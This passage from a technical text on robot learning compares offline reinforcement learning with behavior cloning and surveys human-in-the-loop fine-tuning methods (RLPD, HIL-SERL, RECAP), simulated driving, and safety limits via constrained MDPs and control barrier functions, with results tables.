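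| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

The noise made far more difference than the algorithm. This agrees with the section on continuous motion, where the exponential lower bound also applied to offline reinforcement learning and better data were one way to avoid it. The comparison doesn't include cloning on the noisy data with the intended commands as labels, so it doesn't show how much the values themselves contributed. Untuned CQL was no better than cloning overall. Even after tuning, neither method was clearly better across four tasks with human demonstrations. CQL was ahead on hammering (78 to 71 percent), behind on opening a door (79 to 86), and about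 even on a pen task, and both methods scored zero on the last task. This fits Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that BCQ did better than cloning on machine-generated data but worse on data from a skilled operator.

Newer results have narrowed the gap between offline learning and cloning. Some of offline learning's early advantage came from comparisons with weak cloned policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies that can represent several strategies, such as diffusion policies, often match popular offline methods when trained by cloning alone. On mediocre Hopper data, ordinary cloning scored 52.9, a diffusion policy 65.3 and TD3+BC 59.3, though another offline method, MoRel, reached 95.4.

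*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared cloning with IQL on data from robots with different bodies. On expert data, their scores for walking forward were nearly equal, at 63.3 and 63.4. On recordings from an expert's training, which include its early failures, IQL scored 54.6 and cloning scored 49.7. Averaged over all datasets, IQL had a modest advantage, with 52.1 against 49.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends always running behavior cloning first. If an offline method can't beat cloning, the data may not contain enough information for an improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

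Direct comparisons on real robots are scarce, and Park and Levine write that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning and other imitation. The most successful uses of values on real robots add them to a cloned policy. For example, *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) trains a VLA on both good and bad actions, each with a text label for its estimated quality, and requests high-quality actions when the robot is working. According to *RL Token* (2026), RECAP more than doubled a robot's throughput on tasks such as making espresso, but RECAP also collects new data between rounds of offline training, so this result is weak evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

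### Long tasks and very large datasets

If poor coverage were the only problem, enough data should solve it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They used four of the hardest tasks in a simulated benchmark, including rearranging eight cubes, solving button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. To make learning easier, they gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that the data didn't cover.

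Neither behavioral cloning nor any of three offline reinforcement learning methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Performance often leveled off long before the billionth step. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the hardest ones. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same script, so the script's behavior was varied enough.

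Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Each Bellman target contains an estimate of the next state's value, so its error passes to the state before, where training adds a new one. They isolated this with a simulated combination lock, in which the right choice between two actions moves the learner forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning got worse faster than a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate:

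y = r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ⁶³·r(63) + γ⁶⁴ · max Q(s(64), a′).

With no discount, if each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a value 4,096 steps from the goal would be off by about 41. With the longer targets, covering that distance would take only 64 updates, and the error would be 0.64.

These longer targets also improved results on the robot tasks. SHARSA, the team's method, also shortens the policy's task by choosing intermediate goals, and it generally benefited most from additional data. But longer targets have a drawback in mixed data, because they credit an action with whatever the original operator did over the next 64 steps, good or bad.

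Shortening the horizon can also discard necessary information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that good and bad policies can become indistinguishable to an algorithm that learns only from fixed-length segments, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, a loose grasp may look as good as a firm one in every one-second segment before the screwdriver falls. Shorter horizons often help, as the other paper shows, but they aren't safe for every task.

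### Why pessimism about value is not safety

Words like "conservative" and "pessimistic" describe how an algorithm estimates reward, not how cautiously the robot will behave. Suppose one policy earns 100 in 99 runs out of 100 but injures someone in the other, for a reward of −1,000, so its average is 89. A second policy earns 85 in every run and never hurts anyone. Even with perfect value estimates, offline learning will choose the first because its average is higher. Constrained offline methods, which the section on safe limits covers, add a separate limit on expected harm.

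The averages also hide large differences between runs. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test runs with the average for several trained policies. Policies trained by interacting with the simulator varied little, but those from every offline method varied greatly, even TD3+BC, which has no randomness in its actions. Performance also depended on exactly when training stopped, and an engineer who can't test the robot has no reliable way to choose when to stop. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies were reaching states outside the data, as cloned policies do, and say this calls into question the use of offline learning where safety is critical.

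Penalizing rare actions can make a robot less safe. If the dataset contains thousands of ordinary movements near a person but only one emergency stop, a pessimistic algorithm will penalize the stop more than any of the movements because the dataset contains the least evidence about it.

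## Adding a limited amount of the robot's own experience

If failed attempts do no serious damage, even a little practice can correct the extrapolation errors that remain after offline learning. The methods in this section start from demonstrations, scripts or other recorded data and then let the robot practice for a limited time, in one case only 15 minutes.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

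Off-policy algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which training draws random samples. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to put them in the buffer before the robot makes its first move.

In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) combined demonstrations with a limited amount of the robot's own experience. A reward is *sparse* if it arrives only when the task succeeds. A robot that moves at random may never get a plug into its socket, which would leave every reward in its buffer at zero and give the Q-function nothing to learn from. One demonstration puts a success in the buffer, and the Bellman updates carry its value back to the earlier steps.

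DDPGfD adds demonstrations to the off-policy algorithm DDPG and keeps them permanently in the replay buffer. It samples a step more often if the network predicted its value badly, and it gives demonstration steps extra sampling priority. It never directly trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. On four simulated insertion tasks, it outperformed plain DDPG without needing a hand-designed reward for partial progress. With DDPGfD, a real robot also learned to insert a flexible clip into a rigid part.

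### QT-Opt: from scripted grasps to 96 percent

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a script in place of human demonstrators, and far more data. Seven robot arms tried to pick objects out of bins for about 800 robot hours over four months. Arms moving at random would rarely have lifted anything, so a randomized script steered them toward plausible grasps, and it succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time. Once a learned policy succeeded 50 percent of the time, it took over the data collection. The 580,000 recorded grasp attempts therefore came from both the script and earlier policies.

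The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of a run, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step. The system checked the outcome with a camera, so nobody had to label the runs.

QT-Opt has no actor network. To choose an action, it draws 64 candidates, scores them with the Q-function, fits a Gaussian to the best six, and draws another 64 from it. It uses the same search to find the maximum in the Bellman target.

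Trained on the 580,000 off-policy grasps alone, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 87 percent of attempts. The policy then collected about 28,000 more grasps as it continued to train, and its success rate rose to 96 percent. These new grasps made up less than 5 percent of the data, and collecting them would have taken about 40 robot hours at the earlier rate.

Kalashnikov and colleagues think the policy's own attempts helped because they exposed actions whose value the Q-function overestimated. That is plausible, since offline learning lacks this correction. But they did not test adding 28,000 more scripted grasps instead, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the data being on-policy and how much from having more data. Success was lower on a harder test, in which one robot had 30 attempts per trial to empty a bin of 28 objects. It grasped something in 76 percent of attempts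 and emptied the bin in two of five trials.

Even 87 percent is a strong result for learning from recorded data. The task suited offline learning because the data contained many failures as well as successes and no run lasted more than 20 steps. It also suited practice on the robot, because a missed grasp wasted only a few seconds and the arms ran unattended at night and on weekends. At least 70 percent of the scripted attempts failed, a rate that would be unacceptable for a helicopter.

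### Why performance can drop when practice begins

Reinforcement learning can make a cloned policy worse, even if the policy already works fairly well. Cloning trains only the policy, so the Q-function starts with arbitrary values. Suppose the cloned command is 0.3, which is correct, but the untrained Q-function gives larger commands higher values. The first updates move the command to 0.4 and then 0.5, and the robot has to fail several times before the values improve. Training the Q-function on successful demonstrations beforehand helps only partly, because extrapolation error can still give bad actions high values.

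Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019) studied this transition in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance in Dense and Sparse Reward Environments*. Their method, Cycle-of-Learning, trains the policy and the Q-function together, first on demonstrations alone and then during practice. In both phases, it minimizes a weighted sum of

- the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's
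- the Q-function's error on its Bellman targets
- −Q(s, π(s)), which falls when the policy chooses actions with higher estimated values.

The Q-function has already learned from the demonstrations when practice begins, and the objective doesn't suddenly change. In simulated lunar lander and drone landing tasks, the policy moved from imitation to reinforcement learning without a drop in performance. Goecks and colleagues also found that keeping the imitation term during practice helped stabilize learning, but this term keeps pulling the policy toward the demonstrator's actions, even where the policy has found better ones.

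### RLPD: half old data, half new

RLPD, from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), doesn't clone the demonstrator at all. It is a version of Soft Actor-Critic that works as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations or other prior data in one buffer, and open a second, empty buffer for the robot's own experience.
2. Run the current policy and store each step in the second buffer.
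3. Draw a training batch, half from each buffer.
4. Move the Q-function toward the reward plus the discounted value of the action that the current policy would take next.
5. Adjust the policy toward actions with higher estimated values, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times for each new step on the robot.

The equal split gives demonstrations a lot of influence at first. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the buffer of the robot's own experience has grown to 20,000, training uses each demonstrated step ten times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

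Repeating the updates lets the robot learn more from each second of operation, but extrapolation error can also grow with each update. RLPD therefore applies *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the Q-network and keeps its estimates for unfamiliar actions from growing without limit. It can also train several Q-functions and use the lowest estimate from a random subset as the target. Neither measure forces the policy to stay close to the demonstrations.

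RLPD's policy starts with no skill, so it has none to lose when practice begins. But the robot's first actions are nearly random, so on a real machine, something other than the policy has to keep them acceptably safe.

### HIL-SERL: practice with a person watching

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined RLPD with human takeovers. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns a task in four stages:

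1. A person operates the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these images provides the reward.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practices with RLPD, and the person takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The person intervenes less and less as the policy improves, and eventually not at all.

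HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections in both buffers and the policy's own actions only in the second. HG-DAgger, the method in which a person takes over from an unsafe policy, would copy these corrections, but HIL-SERL only estimates their value, so it can later replace them with better actions.

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on one- and two-armed tasks, and the table compares it with imitation learning. For most tasks, the imitation policy was trained with HG-DAgger, using as many runs and about as many interventions as HIL-SERL. The last two tasks involve movements too fast for a person to intervene usefully, so the imitation policy learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

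| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation → HIL-SERL (%) | Seconds per run, imitation → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 → 100 | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 → 100 | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95 → 100 | 7.2 → 4.2 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 | 41 → 100 | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2 → 100 | 9.1 → 7.2 |
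| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 → 100 | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 → 100 | 3.9 → 3.8 |

Across all 12 separately trained tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time and HIL-SERL succeeded every time. With 100 trials per task, a method with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. HIL-SERL completes tasks faster because it discounts later rewards, which favors quick solutions, while imitation also copies the operator's hesitations.

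Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the interventions mattered a great deal. With neither demonstrations nor interventions, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no interventions, it flipped the object every time, but inserted the memory card in only 48 percent of trials and never assembled the dashboard.

Human interventions can mislead the learner. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because these inflate the value estimates early in training. The Q-function probably learns to expect success from states where the policy alone would have failed. Operators also correct the robot consistently in some states and inconsistently in others, so *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) holds the policy less closely to the corrections where they vary.

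During practice, a low-level controller limited how hard the arm could push, because the policy still tried random actions. The computer started up after the robot fitted the parts, which suggests that the robot handled them gently. The robot also coped when people moved the circuit board or forced its gripper open, but Luo and colleagues reported these tests only as examples, without success rates.

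### AutoSERL: replacing the person with a script

AutoSERL, the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), reduces the operator's workload by generating the interventions automatically from a single demonstration.

A window slides along the demonstrated path as the run proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner guides the gripper back to within half a centimeter of it. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target object, it retreats to a safe point and replays the next stretch of the demonstration. After a successful run with fewer than ten interventions, the guidance switches off permanently.

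AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, which included inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. Training took 8 to 45 minutes, and on five of the six tasks it took no longer than HIL-SERL. A learner that started with 20 demonstrations and trained for the same time without interventions succeeded in at most 20 of 50 trials.

All the parts of the guidance were necessary. Without the rule for jams, the robot did worse than with no guidance, because the window could steer it into positions where it got stuck. In the drawer task, guidance that never switched off eventually made the policy worse. With the full system, the policy inserted the plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

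AutoSERL still needs a person to mark each run as a success or failure and to choose the recovery points. Its main comparisons kept every object in the same place, and each task involved one held object and one target. A single path contains little information about other ways of failing. AutoSERL's script could not recover when the gripper closed on nothing while transferring a ring, whereas the newer, more adaptive method in *UniIntervene++* (2026) reopened the gripper and tried again. That method averaged 89.67 percent success on five real tasks, but on some tasks automatic help alone produced no further successful runs, so a person had to step in.

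### Learned corrections to a frozen policy

Another way to make early practice tolerable is to keep a working policy in charge and learn only small changes to its commands. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, call their version ResFiT. They first train a policy by behavior cloning and freeze it. A second, smaller network sees the current observation and the frozen policy's command, and outputs a correction:

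command to the robot = frozen policy's command + learned correction.

An engineer can limit the size of the corrections to the frozen policy's actions, so early practice stays close to behavior that already works reasonably well. The frozen policy plans 30 steps at a time for 29 joints, or 870 numbers, which is too many for reinforcement learning to adjust efficiently. The corrections adjust only the 29 numbers for the current step, and they let the robot react partway through a 30-step plan.

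ResFiT trains its correction network much as RLPD does, drawing half of each batch from demonstrations, using layer normalization and making several updates per step. In simulation, about four updates per step gave most of the benefit. On one task, ResFiT converged after about 200,000 steps, while an on-policy method that also learned corrections took 40 million.

Ankile and colleagues then trained a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. Its cloned policy picked up a small woolly ball in 14 percent of trials. After 134 practice runs, about 15 minutes of robot time, it succeeded in 64 percent. On a second task, handing a package from one hand to the other, 343 runs (76 minutes) raised success from 23 to 64 percent. The evaluator ran both policies from the same starting positions without knowing which was which.

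Luo and colleagues had found corrections far less useful. In their tests, an earlier residual method flipped an object in 97 percent of trials but never inserted the memory card or assembled the dashboard. They attribute the failures to the underlying cloned policy, which they say was too imprecise for those tasks. ResFiT's base policies were weak too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The tasks and learning algorithms also differed. A hand that misses a ball by a centimeter needs only a small correction, while assembling a dashboard takes many precise movements in a row. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a strategy fundamentally different from the one it started with.

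That restriction helps with safety. Policies trained without a frozen base became faster but more aggressive, and the team considered them unsuitable for a real robot. The humanoid also had wrist force limits and a self-collision check, and a person reset the scene and judged every run.

### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

RLPD and its descendants train small networks for single tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, applied a different method, RECAP, to a VLA built by the company Physical Intelligence. RECAP retrains the model between rounds of work instead of updating it continuously:

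1. Pre-train a value function and the VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of one task.
3. Let the robot do the task. A person marks each run as a success or failure, and in some runs an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task, including the demonstrations.
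5. Use it to label each recorded action as good or bad, and retrain the VLA with these labels.
6. Return to step 3.

Each round of retraining restarts from the pre-trained networks, because errors might otherwise build up from one round to the next.

### How RECAP labels an action

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful run and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. In a successful run, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function is a network trained on the rewards that followed each recorded moment. Training never uses estimated values of untried actions, which avoids the main source of extrapolation error. However, the value function measures how well the mixture of operators and older policies did from each state, which may be worse than the best policy could do.

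The advantage of an action compares the predictions one second (50 steps) apart:

A = −50 + V(one second later) − V(now).

Suppose the value function predicts that finishing a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 930 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If it predicts 990, the robot has made only 10 steps of progress, so the advantage is −40. As Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains, comparing predictions this way can reveal the cause of a failure. If a robot struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine, the mistake may have been grasping the holder at a bad angle earlier.

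RECAP turns the advantage into a label by comparing it with a threshold. In most tasks, about 40 percent of the robot's own data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, RECAP uses a higher threshold, so only about 10 percent counts as positive. The VLA receives the label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns to predict the recorded action given that text. When the VLA controls the robot, it always receives the positive label.

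Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) · P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o),

where o is the observation and π(a | o) is the behavior in the data. Suppose the data contain two grasps equally often, and one earns a positive label 60 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. When asked for a positive action, the policy chooses the better grasp 75 percent of the time. Squaring the ratio of probabilities would raise this to 90 percent, but pushing too hard in this direction can make the robot's motions too aggressive. The team therefore relied mainly on the threshold.

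The operator's corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is imperfect, since operators don't always act optimally and taking over disrupts the run. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. The robot then uses its own runs to refine details such as speed, which a person can hardly correct mid-movement.

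### What RECAP achieved

A two-armed robot made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. *Throughput*, the number of successful runs per hour, more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, compared with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Failures on these tasks fell by about half. Success exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

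The appendix of an earlier version, *π*0.6* (2025), lists 414 autonomous runs and 429 runs with corrections for espresso. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous runs raised throughput by 50 percent without any corrections. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so results from a single round can be misleading.

The team also compared RECAP with two other ways of turning values into a policy, but only on the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions with greater weight, reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. It gives bad actions so little weight that it effectively discards much of the data, whereas RECAP trains on all of it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy method, normally collects fresh data after every few updates, which is impractical on a real robot. The team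 had to keep PPO's updates very small to prevent instability, and the method performed poorly. Both alternatives used the same robot data as RECAP, which slightly favored them because RECAP's improving policies had collected it.

In another test, the shirt started in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot folded it correctly 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to autonomous practice, but the appendix of the 2025 version lists 658 runs with human corrections for the same experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human help.

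RECAP still needs people to label runs, make corrections and reset the scene. It explores only through the policy's own randomness and whatever the operator demonstrates. The team did not systematically test the thresholds or the rule of always labeling corrections as positive. It also evaluated each policy in the setting where the policy had practiced, so the results show gains in task success and speed but provide little evidence about robustness.

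### Who gets credit for a rescued run?

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) questions how methods such as RECAP assign credit when a person and a policy each control the robot for part of a run. Suppose the robot crumples a paper bag, the operator straightens it, and the robot finishes the job. If the whole run counts as a success, a value function may learn that crumpled bags lead to success and fail to mark the crumpling as a mistake.

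The HABC method uses the outcome of a run only for the part after the last intervention, because only that part depends on the current policy alone. It also trains two value estimates, one predicting whether the robot can still succeed and the other how many steps it will need. How strongly the policy copies an action depends more on the success estimate when success is uncertain and more on the step estimate when success is likely.

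On three two-armed tasks with soft bags and pouches, HABC raised success from 36, 44 and 12 percent to 92, 88 and 38 percent, though the final figures include extra rounds of training. After the first stage, when all the methods had practiced for the same amount of time, HABC reached 60, 78 and 22 percent, ahead of the alternatives. One alternative used RECAP's threshold but not its text label, so the experiment doesn't show that HABC beats the full RECAP method. The objection about credit is still reasonable, particularly for a robot that often needs rescuing.

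### What a failed attempt can damage

Most of the real tasks in this section could hardly injure anyone who stays out of the arms' reach. A badly folded shirt, a crushed box or a missed grasp does no harm, and a badly inserted memory card costs some money. Making espresso is riskier because hot coffee can scald someone, and a fast-moving whip could hurt an eye. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) addresses failures during practice that require a person to step in, such as spilling water or breaking glass. It adds a learned warning signal and a recovery policy to make these failures rarer.

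Luo and colleagues and Amin and colleagues measured success and speed but not harm, and a faster robot may also hit harder. Their results are therefore strong evidence that a little practice improves performance when mistakes have minor consequences, but they don't justify practicing near people or with a machine that a failure would destroy.

### BC-SAC: practicing dangerous driving in simulation

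A car can't practice near-collisions on public roads. The ChauffeurNet team at Waymo had suggested exploring rare situations in simulation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) followed this approach in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, training a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human city driving and on practice in a simulator.

Their method, BC-SAC, adds behavior cloning to Soft Actor-Critic. The policy maximizes

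E[Q(s, a) + H(π)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)].

The first average is over the policy's own simulated driving, and H is the bonus for randomness. The second average is over the human recordings and equals behavior cloning's logarithmic loss with the sign reversed. The number λ sets how strongly the policy imitates people.

The reward only penalizes collisions and leaving the road. A car could avoid both and still drive strangely, and training on the human data discourages this without anyone having to define good driving. The reward matters most just before a collision, where the recordings provide almost no guidance.

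Lu and colleagues grouped their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy ones, which the recordings covered. In the hardest group, BC-SAC reduced failures by more than 38 percent, a substantial gain that still left up to 62 percent of them. The other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the car did, so the tests don't measure how a real driver would respond to an unexpected maneuver.

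Later systems have made the practice more realistic. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built photorealistic simulations from recordings of real streets so that a policy could practice with camera images. It too kept an imitation term during reinforcement learning, to make the car drive more like a person. In new simulated streets, the resulting policy collided a third as often as policies trained by imitation alone.

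Human data may not be essential if the simulator is good enough. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy through 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving among copies of itself, without human demonstrations. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. However, it was given the positions of other road users, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

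## Keeping a learned policy within safe limits

The driving policies in the previous section avoid collisions because each collision lowers their reward. But a policy that maximizes average reward will cause rare harm if the same behavior earns enough reward elsewhere (see the section on offline learning). A larger penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Engineers therefore often set a limit on harm separately from the reward.

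### A limit on average and a limit at every step

The most common formulation, a *constrained Markov decision process*, gives each action a cost c as well as a reward r. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Σ γ^t · r(t)], subject to E[Σ γ^t · c(t)] ≤ b,

where γ is the discount and b is a budget. Suppose each step that the arm spends too close to a person costs 1, the budget is 10 per run, and there is no discount. A policy that keeps its distance in 99 runs but presses against someone for all 1,000 steps of the hundredth has an average cost of exactly 10, so it meets the limit.

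*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) also measures the average cost of the worst 20 percent of runs. In this example, that average is 50, so readers can at least see that some runs are much worse than others.

Constrained algorithms may not keep even the average number of safety violations within its limit. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 0.05 falls per run for two standard constrained methods. One of them, CPO, averaged 0.96 falls per run on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot.

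A safety limit can apply on average or at every step of every run. An average limit is reasonable for gear wear or energy use, but keeping a blade from touching a hand requires a limit at every step. Enforcing that kind of limit requires looking ahead. A car moving at 20 m/s toward a wall 10 m away hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 33 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The set of states treated as safe must therefore exclude those from which harm is unavoidable.

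### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B gives each state a number, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In every state it covers, the robot must have at least one available command for which

dB/dt ≥ −α · B,

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts at B(0), it is still at least B(0) · e^(−αt) after t seconds, so a robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it.

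A *safety filter* applies the condition to a learned policy's commands. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, write the robot's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state x changes when the command u is zero, and g describes the effect of the command. If the policy proposes the command p, the filter chooses the u that minimizes

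‖u − p‖², subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α · B(x) ≥ 0.

The expression after "subject to" is the barrier condition with dB/dt written out. It is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to check every command. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change the command.

### An arm that must stay half a meter away

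Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.5 m from the person beside the workbench. If d is the distance between them in meters, the simplest barrier is the remaining margin, B = d − 0.5. With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 2 · (d − 0.5) meters per second. The table shows what the filter does when the policy commands an approach speed of 0.5 m/s.

| Distance | Margin | Highest approach speed | Speed after the filter |
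|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | must retreat at 0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s |

The filter limits only the arm's speed toward the person. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s toward the person and 0.3 m/s sideways at a distance of 0.6 m, the filter reduces the speed toward the person to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. An arm that starts 0.8 m away and always approaches at the highest permitted speed has 4 cm of margin left after one second, and in theory the margin never reaches zero.

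In practice, this depends on several assumptions:

- *The arm can slow down quickly enough.* Following the limit requires a deceleration of twice the current speed, so 1.2 m/s² at 0.6 m/s. If the motors can't provide that, the barrier has to take speed into account as well as distance.
- *The filter checks often enough.* At 0.8 m, the limit of 0.6 m/s would use up the whole 0.3 m margin in half a second, which is how long a chunk of 25 actions lasts. The filter therefore has to check every command, even if the policy plans in chunks.
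- *The distance is correct.* If the sensor reads 5 cm too much, the arm stops at 0.45 m.
- *The person stands still.* If someone leans in at 0.5 m/s when the arm is 0.6 m away, the arm has to retreat at 0.3 m/s. If they lunge at 2 m/s and the arm can retreat at only 1 m/s, no command satisfies the condition.

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) also warn in *V-OCBF* that limits on a robot's commands can mean no allowed command satisfies a hand-designed barrier. The engineer then needs a fallback, such as stopping the arm and making it yield to pressure.

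### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

A barrier based on distance is easy to define for one slow arm. With many joints, high speeds or camera images, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones and also leaves the robot a safe command everywhere is much harder to find. Automatic methods that guarantee a correct barrier don't scale beyond a few dimensions, according to Tabbara and Sibai.

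Robey, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, fit the barrier to recordings of safe behavior instead. Their method assumes that the engineer knows the robot's dynamics and works as follows:

1. Draw a small ball of radius ε around every recorded state. The learned safe set must lie inside the union of these balls.
2. Sample artificial states from a thin layer around that region and label them unsafe, whether or not they are.
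3. Find a smooth function that is positive at the recorded states, apart from those close to the edge, and negative at the artificial ones.
4. Require the function to satisfy the barrier condition at each recorded state, with some room to spare, when the robot takes the expert's recorded action.

The extra room in step 4 extends the result from the recorded states to the space between them. If the condition holds with 0.1 to spare at a recorded state, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most 5 per meter, then the condition holds anywhere within 2 cm of that state. If every point in the region is that close to a recorded state, the barrier is valid throughout the region.

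Meeting this requirement can take an enormous amount of data. A grid with 2 cm spacing over a one-meter range has 50 points in one dimension, 2,500 in two, and about 16 billion in six. Demonstrations help because they only have to cover the part of the space the task uses. They should also show the expert moving away from danger, because those actions make the barrier condition easier to satisfy.

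Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem on a small two-dimensional system. They then simulated two aircraft that would have collided under their ordinary controllers. They trained one barrier on 400 runs of an automatic controller and another on data from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. Both barriers prevented collisions from every starting position tested, though they kept the aircraft farther apart than a barrier derived by hand did. These tests support the method, but they don't prove that the neural-network barriers are valid everywhere.

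### Why safe runs leave the boundary uncertain

If the arm never comes closer than 0.8 m to anyone in the demonstrations, the recordings look the same whether the true limit is 0.5 m or 0.75 m. A learner that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe will keep the arm unnecessarily far away, while one that extrapolates may let it come too close. Robey and colleagues chose the cautious option, so the states they artificially label "unsafe" are ones whose safety is unknown.

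People can narrow this uncertainty without hurting themselves. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen et al., 2024), users demonstrate states that are nearly dangerous. For example, the robot holds still while the user moves an arm to distances that feel too close. These states should surround the truly dangerous ones, so the robot can't reach a dangerous state without first entering a nearly dangerous one.

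SECURE trains a network to give positive values to states from the task demonstrations and negative values to nearly dangerous ones. While the robot works, SECURE samples several actions from the policy, discards those that violate the barrier condition and averages the rest. If the average is unsafe, SECURE uses the safe action closest to that average. The table compares SECURE with behavior cloning and AIRL, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. Each cell gives the success rate, then the rate of dangerous events, in percent.

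| Task | Behavior cloning | AIRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive among 16 other cars (simulated) | 18 / 66 | 47 / 75 | 49 / 4 |
| Push a tall block without toppling it (simulated) | 23 / 72 | 53 / 31 | 97 / 0 |
| Cut food beside a person (real robot) | 70 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 90 / 0 |

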